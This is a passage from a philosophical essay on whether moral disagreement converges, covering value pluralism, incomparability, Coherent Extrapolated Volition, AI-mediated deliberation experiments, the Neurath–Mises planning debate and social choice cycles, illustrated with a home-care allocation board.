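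Smith's theory therefore requires convergence, and he needs separate grounds for expecting it. He points to slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, where argument helped turn deep disagreement into wide agreement. This history is encouraging but hard to interpret, because some of the agreement came from force and upbringing. American slavery, for example, ended in a war, and later generations grew up under the winning side's laws.

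David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could occupy the fully informed standpoint. Sobel argued that a person must know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fairly, and that experiencing one can make it impossible to know what the other is like. Someone raised in a closed religious community knows what it is like to live there without having tried the alternatives. A person who has sampled a thousand other lives can't have that experience. She could live the lives one at a time and forget each before starting the next, but she would then have to recover all the memories to compare them, and it isn't clear why her reaction at that moment should be authoritative.

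Rosati objected that the same information affects people differently depending on their character. A timid person and a bold one who learn every detail of a mountaineer's life will not be moved by the same details. To take in all the information, a person might have to change so much that her new desires would have no obvious authority over her old self. The third board member could reasonably ask why he should adopt the weights of a fully informed version of himself who has little in common with him.

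### The argument from moral diversity

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), used the variety of moral codes as an argument against moral facts. Scientists usually disagree because they lack evidence about facts that exist, but he thought moral disagreement mostly reflects people's different ways of life. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than living monogamously because they saw that it was right. Mackie concluded that different ways of life explain the variety better than most societies perceiving the moral facts badly.

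The usual reply is that much of the variety has other sources. Two societies may share a principle but live in different conditions or hold different beliefs about the world. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood and reflected on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. Self-interest is the most obvious such influence. Slave owners had money at stake, as does an insurer that decides who gets extra care.

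Brandt had looked for a case that such a reply couldn't explain. While studying the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s, he learned that children played roughly with captured birds, which seldom survived, and that adults didn't seem to mind. He asked whether the Hopi believed that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found no such belief, and concluded that their disagreement with most White Americans about animal suffering might be fundamental. Michele Moody-Adams later doubted that an outsider could rule out every relevant difference in belief. Both have a point, though it is hard to see what fieldwork could settle her doubt.

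Parfit's claim has a similar weakness. Nobody has ever met his conditions, so when two thoughtful people keep disagreeing, a defender can always say that one of them is biased or hasn't finished reflecting. That charge needs evidence other than the conclusion the person reached. It would be a sign of bias if the board could show that members with relatives on the waiting list gave waiting order more weight, but not if one member simply still preferred plan C.

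### Reasonable disagreement

John Rawls gave a different explanation of lasting disagreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993), one that does not depend on anyone being biased or ignorant. He called its causes the burdens of judgement. The evidence on a hard question is complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter can still weigh them differently. Concepts such as need and fairness are vague in borderline cases, and a person's whole experience affects how she applies them. A nurse who has spent twenty years visiting isolated patients and an accountant who has had to close wards will interpret the same table differently without either being careless. Rawls added that there are often different kinds of moral consideration on each side, which some philosophers think have no common unit, and that no institution has room for every value.

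Rawls inferred that free people who reason in good faith will go on disagreeing, and that a government should plan for it. He didn't infer that there are no correct answers. He was describing people with ordinary lives and limited time, so his view is compatible with Parfit's, which is about people with unlimited knowledge and reflection. Even people with identical values could reach different conclusions if they had different resources for reasoning. A board that has to fill 100 places this year is in the situation Rawls described.

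In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, the philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues from people's behaviour that in most political disputes, and possibly all, every party believes at least implicitly that there is a correct answer. Friends with different tastes choosing a restaurant need only a fair way to combine their preferences, but doctors choosing between two treatments, only one of which will save the patient, need a procedure that is likely to find the right one. Mulligan thinks politics is mostly like the doctors' case.

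The difference affects how a group should vote. If the doctors judge independently and each has a probability *p* of being right, the best rule gives each vote a weight proportional to

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Mulligan's example has two junior doctors who are right 70% of the time and a specialist who is right 85% of the time. The weights are 0.847 for each junior and 1.73 for the specialist, so the specialist outvotes them both. A junior doctor who called this unfair would be forgetting the patient. (The patient gains very little in this example, since a simple majority vote would be right 84.7% of the time.)

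Mulligan tests his view on disputes that look like clashes of taste. In one example, a city has $10 million for culture, and its residents disagree about whether to renovate the libraries or found a ballet company. An alderman proposes choosing whichever would make the city happier. If the residents accept this, their question has a correct answer. On climate change, Mulligan thinks that opponents of carbon taxes mainly doubt that the climate is changing, and that both sides would act if they were sure it was. He acknowledges that people who accept the science still differ over discount rates and duties to future generations, but takes this to show only that the question is complicated. Abortion divides people because each side thinks the other is wrong about morality. He says that people who share no more specific goal still share the "thin" goal of choosing the just policy.

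He concludes that people should sometimes refuse the power to impose their own views. Suppose the government offers a careful voter the power to impose her firm view on abortion. If she thinks majority rule is more likely than she is to find the right answer, she should refuse, even though she expects the majority to choose the policy she thinks wrong.

Mulligan is probably right that people see their disputes as having a correct answer. Simmons and Sinha, who objected to the new lung score, wrote as people who thought the OPTN board had made a mistake. But that belief is not evidence that inquiry would find the answer. The alderman's proposal works only if the residents agree that happiness should decide, and a home-care board that proposed to maximise total welfare would be proposing one of the criteria in dispute. A thin goal doesn't help much either, because the board could vote unanimously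 for "the just plan" and still split between A, B and C. The voting rule also requires each person's probability of being right. Hospitals can estimate this for doctors from their patients' outcomes, but nobody has a record of which past weights were correct. Mulligan accepts that if some values are truly plural, the parties have no shared goal to search for and his model doesn't apply.

### A proposal to compute the convergence

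If people would agree under ideal conditions, a sufficiently capable computer might predict what they would agree on before those conditions exist. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed predicting this agreement and acting on it as the first goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than people. The AI would model people's minds in whatever detail the predictions required. It would estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed.

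In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. The AI would predict that the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by the plan, so it would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated wishes.

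Yudkowsky named three ways a prediction can be a poor guide. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone might become either of two quite different people. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. The AI would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, and great distance or spread would count more heavily against a "do this" than against a "don't". A strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled wish of 60%. Later in the same essay, he reclassified these rules as features of a society that people might choose, rather than part of the starting procedure.

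Where the extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI would leave people's options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, illustrates this with pizza. Nearly everyone would want the AI to prevent human extinction, but people would never agree on the best topping, so the AI should prevent extinction and leave the choice of topping to them. This works for pizza because each person can have a different one, but a home-care place that goes to one applicant can't go to another, and leaving all 100 places undecided would itself be a decision to help nobody. For two people who must share one kind of juice, Arbital suggests finding a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and flipping a coin over who wins, which would settle the choice but not resolve the disagreement.

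The main criticism of the proposal is that people's extrapolated wishes may not agree on much, in which case the result depends on rules the designers chose. Yudkowsky himself thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find. He also called it "a real possibility" that 80% of people would turn out selfish on reflection and vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a built-in list of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone else. As a safeguard, he would allow a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off.

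Thomas Cederborg showed how much the combining rule can matter, in a criticism that Arbital added in 2023. Suppose that delegates for each person's extrapolated wishes bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose also that 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For the other 99%, the value of failing to agree is

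$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

An empty future has a value of zero, so they would do better to give up everything than to let the bargaining fail. The 1% could therefore demand that they give up everything. Yudkowsky accepted this as reason enough to reject the random choice as a starting point for the bargaining.

The designers also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. For the home-care programme, they could choose those of the board, the applicants or every taxpayer in the city, and each group could converge on a different set of weights. Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to be value-laden terms.

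### What happens when people deliberate

Nobody can run Yudkowsky's calculation, but researchers have measured what happens when ordinary people get some information and time to argue. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, after which the researchers interview them again.

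List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) analysed nine of these polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. Participants had ranked the options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and flights from an airport in New Haven. The researchers examined whether participants came to agree on the best option, and whether they came to see the options as lying along the same line.

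For example, coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and natural gas is in between. People who see the choice this way may favour any of the three, but they won't rank gas last. A ranking is single-peaked on a line if the options get steadily less attractive in both directions from the favourite. The researchers' index is the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on one common line. A high value makes majority votes less likely to form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

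| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average index before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The starting values aren't directly comparable, because the index can't fall below two-thirds when participants strictly rank three options but can go lower when they rank more. List and colleagues made a rough adjustment for this and found the same pattern of changes. The increase was larger among participants who knew more at the end (0.147) than among the rest (0.052), which suggests that people were learning about the options and not just copying politicians they trusted.

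Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell slightly. People did change their minds over the weekend, since the option that would beat every other head-to-head changed on eight issues. But they mostly came away with a clearer shared idea of what they disagreed about. A home-care board that deliberated this way might agree that the choice was between total years and the queue, and still disagree about how far to go in either direction. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, argues that deliberation can reduce polarisation. Both findings could be true, because people can move closer together without agreeing on the best option.

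A later experiment used a language model as the mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants in small groups, usually of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted statements the group might endorse, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

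The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, although the mediators were trained volunteers from the same pool rather than professionals. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of the question. It rose by about eight points on average. A group of five that moves from a three-to-two split to four-to-one gains 40 points, so the average rise is what would result if one group in five made that move and the others didn't change. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

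In a separate set of groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and agreement didn't change. Even with the mediator, participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of rounds.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population. They found some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, which the researchers thought were likely to be more entrenched, didn't move.

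These figures measure how far people's positions converged, which is weaker evidence than it may seem that their values did. In the assembly, support for a higher minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%. Some of the converts may have come to care more about low-paid workers. Others may have cared all along and stopped believing that a higher minimum would cost jobs, which is the kind of change Friedman expected. The assembly had no fact-finding or expert testimony, but participants could still have picked up factual claims from one another's arguments. People can also agree on a position while holding different values, as when two members of the home-care board weight total years at 0.35 and 0.45 and both choose plan C. To find out whether values had converged, researchers would have to run the fixed-predictions test before and after the discussion.

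The participants also had only about 15 minutes for each question. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. Like Yudkowsky's more ambitious idea, this replaces a person's reflection with a prediction of it. The board could learn something about its members from the representatives' agreement only if each member would have been persuaded by the same arguments as her representative.

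Critics have questioned whether a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. In their original paper, Tessler and colleagues reply to a similar worry that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of the discussion, including its disagreements, without agreeing with all of it. This is a reasonable defence of the system, but it also means that a high endorsement rate doesn't show that people share a view.

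A mediator of this kind also has an objective. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, notes that the system's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave the minority more weight. In the original data, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.36 in the revised statements. The paper also describes an earlier version of the system, for which researchers had tried several ways of scoring a draft. One counted every participant's predicted approval equally, and another counted only the approval of the person who liked the draft least. A board that wanted such a system to help it agree on a weight for the worst-off would first have to choose a scoring rule, and the rules themselves differ in how much weight they give the worst-off.

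## Values without a common measure

Value pluralists think a board member could know everything about plans A and B, reflect for as long as she likes without making a mistake, and still be unable to say which is better. If they are right, some disputes over weights have no correct answer.

The best-known statement of pluralism is the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He argued that liberty, equality and justice are separate goods, that people cannot have all of them in full, and that no single standard measures them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained more exactly what it means for two options to have no ranking.

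### Four claims about plural values

Discussions of pluralism often run together four claims:

- Plurality: several things matter for their own sake, such as healthy years and a fair turn in the queue.
- Incommensurability: no common unit measures all of them.
- Incomparability: for some pairs of options, neither is better and they aren't equally good.
- Unavoidable loss: some choices sacrifice something important whichever way they go.

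Plural values can be commensurable, because someone could care separately about health and income and still accept a fixed rate of exchange between them. People can also compare options that are incommensurable. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that there may be no unit for measuring the enjoyment of watching television against that of falling in love, yet people would not struggle to choose. Loss can be unavoidable even when only one value is at stake. A doctor with one ventilator and two identical patients will lose a life whatever she does, although a single unit measures both options.

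If two options really have no ranking, not even as equals, then no common unit measures everything that matters about them, because any two amounts of a unit are either equal or one is larger.

A common unit often exists for part of what matters. In *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy* (2013), Munda gives the example of comparing fruits by their sugar content, which is useful to someone making juice but ignores everything else about the fruit. The care-management software that scored patients by predicted cost had the same limitation. Every patient's treatment could be measured in dollars, but the amount did not always reflect the patient's need.

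Munda also argues against a common measure on logical grounds. A good basketball player need not be a good person, so being good in a narrow category doesn't imply being good in a wider one. By the same reasoning, a plan that is good for hospital budgets need not be a good plan. A monist, who thinks that all values come down to one, can accept this reasoning because it doesn't rule out overall merit.

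### A small improvement to plan A

Suppose the board member judges that neither A nor B is better. A gains 60 healthy years to B's 50 and follows the queue more closely, but it gains only 5 for the worst-off to B's 20. It is tempting to conclude that she thinks the plans are equally good. Raz and the philosopher Ruth Chang use what Chang calls the small-improvement argument to block that conclusion:

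1. Plan A is neither better nor worse than plan B.
2. Plan A+ is the same as A except that it gains 61 healthy years in total, so A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Someone choosing between two £10 notes would take whichever one came with an extra penny. The board member doesn't react this way. The plans differ by 15 healthy years for the worst-off, and one more year in total doesn't seem to settle the choice.

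A weighted sum can't reproduce her judgement. With weights of 0.5 on total years, 0.2 on the worst-off and 0.3 on waiting order, A and B tie at 0.717. A+ scores 0.725, so the software would choose it over B. Even one extra day of healthy life would break the tie.

### Four explanations of her judgement

Philosophers disagree about why a small improvement does not settle such a choice. The table assumes the board member already accepts every prediction, so any further information would have to be about values.

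| Explanation | How A and B are related | Would more information help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but she doesn't know which | Yes, if she can find out what matters more |
| Incomparability (Raz) | No comparison holds between them | No |
| Parity (Chang) | They are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal | No, she has to commit herself to one |
| Vagueness (John Broome) | It is neither true nor false that A is better | No, although people could agree to use "better" more precisely |

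New predictions could matter whichever of these explanations is correct. For example, if plan B turned out to give the worst-off only 5 years, plan A would be at least as good on every criterion and better on two.

Someone who attributes the difficulty to ignorance would say that A may be slightly worse than B, and that the member is so unsure of this that one extra year doesn't remove her doubt. Goodman proposes asking whether the choice would still be hard if she knew every relevant fact, including facts about what matters. Chang's reply uses a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only how good each tastes to the eater matters. The eater has tried both and is the authority on her own taste. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but it might not make her prefer the pie to the sorbet.

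If Chang is right about the desserts, ignorance can't explain every hard choice, though it could still explain the board's. A person may be the authority on what she enjoys, but no board member is the authority on how much a year for the worst-off ought to count.

Raz thought no comparison held in such cases. He called the options incommensurable, where most later writers say incomparable. Goodman, following Chang, objects that people facing a hard choice sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which would make no sense if the options couldn't be compared. But Raz held that reasons can make two options eligible without ranking them. In his example, a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist has good reasons for either career and acts rationally whichever she picks.

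Chang's own argument for parity starts from options that people can clearly compare. In the home-care example, a version of B that gives the worst-off 5 years is worse than A. Adding a tenth of a year at a time brings that figure to B's 20 years after 150 steps. Chang thinks that such a small change on one criterion can't make two comparable options incomparable. A and B must therefore be comparable, and since neither is better and they aren't equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, parity.

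The same steps can support Broome's explanation. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing all of them does, so an argument built from small steps is suspect when it relies on a vague word. Broome argued in 1997 that "better" is vague in this way. It is true that A is better for low figures, and neither true nor false for some range of higher figures. On his account, the board member can't truthfully assert the first step of the small-improvement argument, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

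According to Chang, a person facing options on a par can create a reason to choose one by committing herself to it. This makes sense for a personal choice such as a career, but a board that commits itself to plan A does so on behalf of the applicants who would have gained from plan B. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) addresses this problem by proposing channels for dissent during a system's design, training and deployment.

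Dobbe and colleagues give the example of Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs, and 40% of the members it wrongly matched were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a serious use. Further tests could establish how many false matches each threshold produces. But Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides also disagreed about whom "protection" was for, since Amazon was thinking of its business customers and the ACLU was thinking of people the police might misidentify.

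### What a single score assumes

For any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. An optimiser that scores each option with a real number therefore treats every pair of options as ranked or tied. If option A is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to option B, the optimiser will still put one above the other or report a tie that any improvement to either option would break.

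*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) concludes that if Berlin was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. That doesn't follow, because Berlin's claim was about a common measure, and people can rank things without one. Anyone who can rank the three home-care plans can number them 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst, and software can maximise that number. Incomparability would rule out a faithful score, but Berlin's pluralism doesn't establish incomparability by itself.

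A weighted sum requires more than a ranking does, because it also fixes a rate of exchange. With equal weights, the home-care formula counts one more year for the worst-off as equal to three more years in the total, however high either figure already is. Someone can reject that fixed rate and still rank all three plans.

Learning the score from people's choices doesn't avoid the problem. Goodman notes that if a diner called Alice picks pie over sorbet, the standard model infers that she finds the pie at least as good, when she may think the two are on a par. A common version of the model allows for random error, and gives the probability of choosing A over B as

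$$P(A) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}}$$

where *u* is the utility of each option. If people pick A half the time, the model gives A and B equal utilities. No pair of utilities would represent options that are neither equal nor ranked. A study that infers weights from choices, as OPTN's did for the lung score, could therefore produce precise weights from people who have no precise view.

Goodman argues that only people can commit themselves to one conception of fairness, and that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. The first claim follows if Chang is right about commitment. But software can be useful without resolving such a choice. It could report which plans it can't rank and leave the choice among them to the board.

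### Methods that keep the criteria separate

Decision analysts can compare plans in several ways without a single set of weights. Each way can rule out some plans, but the board still has to make a choice about values.

The most cautious method keeps every plan on the Pareto frontier. In the home-care example, that leaves A, B and C. Adding criteria usually makes this method less useful because more plans stay on the frontier. If 1,000 plans had values drawn at random and independently on each criterion, about 7 would be on the frontier with two criteria, 29 with three and 76 with four.

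Spizzirri objects that someone eventually has to pick one option from the frontier, which requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision each time. He thinks human decisions don't scale. That is a serious problem for a transplant network, which could hardly convene a committee for every organ, but a board that fills 100 places once a year can make the choice itself.

Agreeing on a range of weights narrows the choice further. Suppose the board agrees only that total years should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with the remainder split equally. C wins in the lower half of that range and B in the upper half, so the board can discard A.

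Ranges can also represent the judgement in the small-improvement argument. If the weight on total years can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, A+ beats A at every weight in the range, but A and A+ each beat B at only some of them. The method therefore ranks A+ above A and leaves both unranked against B. The board still has to choose the ends of the range, and a small change to either end can remove a plan or bring it back.

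Lexical priority puts the criteria in strict order and uses each one only to break ties on those before it. The board doesn't have to decide how many total years equal one year for the worst-off. But each home-care plan is the best on one criterion, so the criterion the board puts first decides the result. If the worst-off come first, a plan that gave them 20.1 years would beat B even if it gained only 25 years in total.

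Minimum thresholds avoid such extreme results, but they can also select any of the plans. Requiring at least 55 healthy years in total leaves only A. Requiring at least 15 for the worst-off leaves only B, and requiring 80% of places to go in waiting order leaves only C. If the board wants at least 50 years in total, 8 for the worst-off and 40% of places in waiting order, no plan passes. The board then has to lower one of these minimums, so it still has to trade one value against another.

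Another family of methods, which the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, compares options in pairs. One plan outranks another if enough criteria favour it and none counts too heavily against it. Suppose two criteria out of three are enough and no single criterion can block a result. Then A outranks B on total years and waiting order, B outranks C on total years and the worst-off, and C outranks A on the worst-off and waiting order, so the comparisons form a circle. Requiring a plan to do better on all three criteria would break the circle, but then no plan would outrank any other.

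### The monist's case

Monists can point out that people make these trade-offs constantly. A city that chooses B over A gives up 10 healthy years in total to gain 15 for the worst-off, whether or not it states an exchange rate. Leaving the rate unstated only makes it harder for applicants to see what the city has done, or to check that it treated last year's applicants the same way.

Pluralists can accept all of this. Choosing B shows that the board found the trade acceptable, without showing that A would have been a mistake or that the same rate applies to every future choice. If fairness to applicants requires one rate for everybody, the board can adopt one as a policy without believing it is correct.

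Monists also argue that people who leave some options unranked can make themselves worse off. Suppose the board has adopted A+. A member proposes B, and the others agree because they don't think B is worse. The next year someone proposes A, and they agree again because they don't think A is worse than B. The board now has A, which it ranks below A+ because A provides one less healthy year and is no better in any other way.

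A board that ranked every plan consistently, and only switched to plans at least as good as its current one, could never end up worse off in this way. The argument is related to the money pump, in which a trader exploits someone's inconsistent preferences by charging for each of a series of swaps.

The pluralist can answer that nothing obliged the board to make either switch. The board could also follow a rule never to adopt a plan it ranks below one it has given up. Under that rule, a board that had given up A+ would refuse A. The monist will object that the rule makes decisions depend on past choices in an odd way. Two boards with the same values might face the same choice between A and B, and only one would be free to choose A.

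This drawback is real but seems tolerable, since courts and committees already let precedent settle choices they might otherwise have made freely. In any case, the argument shows only that a complete ranking would be useful, not that a correct one exists.

### Neurath and Mises on planning without prices

The same dispute divided economists after the First World War. The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath had studied war economies, in which governments planned production directly, and wanted to plan peacetime economies similarly. In March 1919 he became president of the central planning office in revolutionary Bavaria.

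According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*, Neurath rejected both money and hours of labour as a general measure of how good a plan was. He proposed "calculation in kind", which would record in separate units how each plan affected people's food, housing, health, working hours and so on. People would then judge whole plans against each other. He thought they would sometimes have no better method than tossing a coin, and that this was preferable to relying on an inadequate metaphysical theory.

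In 1928 Neurath asked whether an economy should use more coal or put more strain on its workers. The answer might depend on whether water power or solar heat would replace coal. If they would, the country could burn its coal freely, but otherwise thousands of people might later freeze. Neurath thought that no amount of statistics would reduce such a choice to one number. Part of the choice depends on prediction, so an accurate forecast of the future of solar heat would help a great deal, but planners would still have to decide how much hardship today's miners should bear to protect people in the future.

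Ludwig von Mises, an economist of the free-market Austrian School, replied in 1920 that a socialist economy without market prices could not plan rationally. He accepted that an isolated farmer could compare the results of hunting and raising more animals directly, and choose between them. But a modern economy makes thousands of intermediate goods, each with many possible uses. A city deciding whether to build a hospital in steel or brick has to consider what else people could make with the steel. Mises thought that only market prices could combine this information, and that the prices of intermediate goods required private ownership of the means of production.

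The philosopher John O'Neill attributes to Mises the view that a rational choice is always a calculation in a single unit. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, disagrees and cites a passage about a hydroelectric plant that would spoil a waterfall. Mises says that the waterfall's beauty can't enter the monetary calculation, except through lost tourism, but that people must certainly take it into account when they decide whether to build. If Greenwood is right, Mises thought that people needed prices to compare means but had to judge some of the ends directly.

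Neurath tried to show that people could compare means, too, without prices. A battleship's captain considers his course, engines, guns, torpedoes and food without a formula for exchanging torpedoes for armour. The analogy is weaker than Neurath needed, because the captain has one aim and can survey his ship. Greenwood criticises Neurath for refusing to look for a non-market way of making the means of production partly commensurable. Whether a computer could now work out a plan without prices is a separate question from whether the plan's aims have a common measure.

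### Benanav's economy with several criteria

Aaron Benanav of Cornell University has revived Neurath's side of the argument. In *Beyond Capitalism I* (2025), Benanav criticises capitalism for reducing all social values to money. The second instalment, *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (Spanish edition, 2025), describes institutions for an economy that pursues several aims at once. Planners would first discard any option that costs more than another and delivers less in every respect. Benanav thinks the remaining options may be only partially ranked, in which case no algorithm can make the final choice.

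People would spend one digital currency, credits, on their own consumption. Firms would use another, points, to pay for labour and supplies. Nobody could exchange one for the other, and firms couldn't save points or turn them into profit. Each sector would have an Investment Board to decide which large projects to fund. Its members would be technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and communities. A public database called the Data Matrix would track production and forecast the effects of each choice.

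Benanav's design seems to accept part of Mises's argument. Firms would still buy from one another at prices in points, which would give them a common unit for comparing means, but the boards would have no such unit for comparing aims. Mises would have doubted that prices could work without private owners, but his waterfall example allows for the kind of judgement that Benanav gives to the boards.

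Evgeny Morozov, who writes on the politics of technology, criticised the proposal in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter. He argues that it still depends on one higher criterion, namely that decisions must go through the right democratic procedures. He also thinks it contains detailed rules for balancing criteria but much less about where they come from. People's values change as they use a technology. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and people are working out what it means for teaching or friendship while already using them.

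Benanav responded in *A Real Political Economy of Technology* (The Ideas Letter) that his boards would choose between rival projects, each based on a different view of what matters, rather than fix a list of values and weights in advance. Priorities would become clearer as people saw the results. A school could try existing AI tools within its normal budget, but a custom system for a whole district might cost 20 to 30 million points out of an annual education budget of 100 million, so somebody would have to decide what to give up for it.

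This is a good answer to the objection that the boards need weights before they can act. The home-care board could work the same way, hearing the case for plans A, B and C as wholes without asking anyone for a number. Members could back B for different reasons and revise their views after a year of running it.

In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replied that a new value would affect production only once people had made it "comparable, auditable, commensurable". Because firms would have strict budgets, he expected them to treat care and sustainability as further targets to meet efficiently. But he conflates making a value auditable with making it commensurable. The Data Matrix could report carbon emissions in tonnes and working hours in hours without converting either into the other. His worry that unmeasured values would be neglected is harder to dismiss. If the home-care table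 had a column for loneliness, the staff would need some way to count it, and without that count the board could easily forget that loneliness mattered.

Benanav expects the disagreements to continue. In his conference talk *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025), he says he prefers procedures that still work when people permanently disagree about the way forward. His boards would deliberate and then vote on large projects. If several factions had to choose among three projects, the result could depend on how the board counted the votes.

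## What social choice theory proves about combining rankings

Suppose three members of the home-care board each care about only one criterion in the table. Ada wants the most healthy years in total, Ben wants the most for the worst-off, and Cleo wants to allocate places in queue order.

| Member | Favourite | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (total healthy years) | A (60) | B (50) | C (45) |
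| Ben (years for the worst-off) | B (20) | C (10) | A (5) |
| Cleo (waiting order) | C (90%) | A (50%) | B (30%) |

The board votes on two plans at a time. Ada and Cleo prefer A to B, Ada and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so every plan loses to one of the others. According to Econlib, the Marquis de Condorcet had noticed this problem with majority voting by 1785.

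A social choice rule, such as majority voting, is a procedure that turns many people's rankings or valuations into one collective ranking or choice. Bernard Roy's method of comparing plans in pairs produced the same circular ranking as majority voting when it counted criteria instead of people. Chapman (2010), in *Preference, Pluralism, and Proportionality*, explains the connection by imagining a "fanatical fiduciary" for each value, who cares about nothing else. Balancing several values then means satisfying several people, so results about groups also apply to one person with several criteria.

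A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the board votes on A against B and puts the winner up against C, it ends with C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B. Cycles may be uncommon, though. If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle would arise in 12 of the 216 combinations.

### Correcting one forecast

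Suppose the staff correct a mistake in their model and find that plan B would gain 62 healthy years in total, not 50. Ada now ranks B above A. Ben also prefers B to A, so B beats A by two votes to one, and it beats C by the same margin. The cycle has gone, although nobody's values have changed.

Cleo still ranks B last. She accepts the new figure but doesn't care about it, so the correction has given the board a majority without resolving her disagreement with the others. The correction also had to be large enough to change somebody's ranking. If the true figure had been 59, Ada would still have preferred A and the cycle would have remained. If the staff had started with 62 and corrected it to 50, better information would have created the cycle.

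The deliberative polls in the study by List and colleagues reduced the risk of cycles differently, by helping participants see the options as lying along one line. Here, B wins even though the plans don't fit along one line. Each plan is still somebody's last choice, so none can be in the middle.

### Arrow's theorem

The board might hope to find a better rule than majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and at least two people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

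- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Consistency: the collective ranking covers every pair of options, with ties allowed, and has no cycles. If it puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it puts A at least as high as C.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
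- No dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

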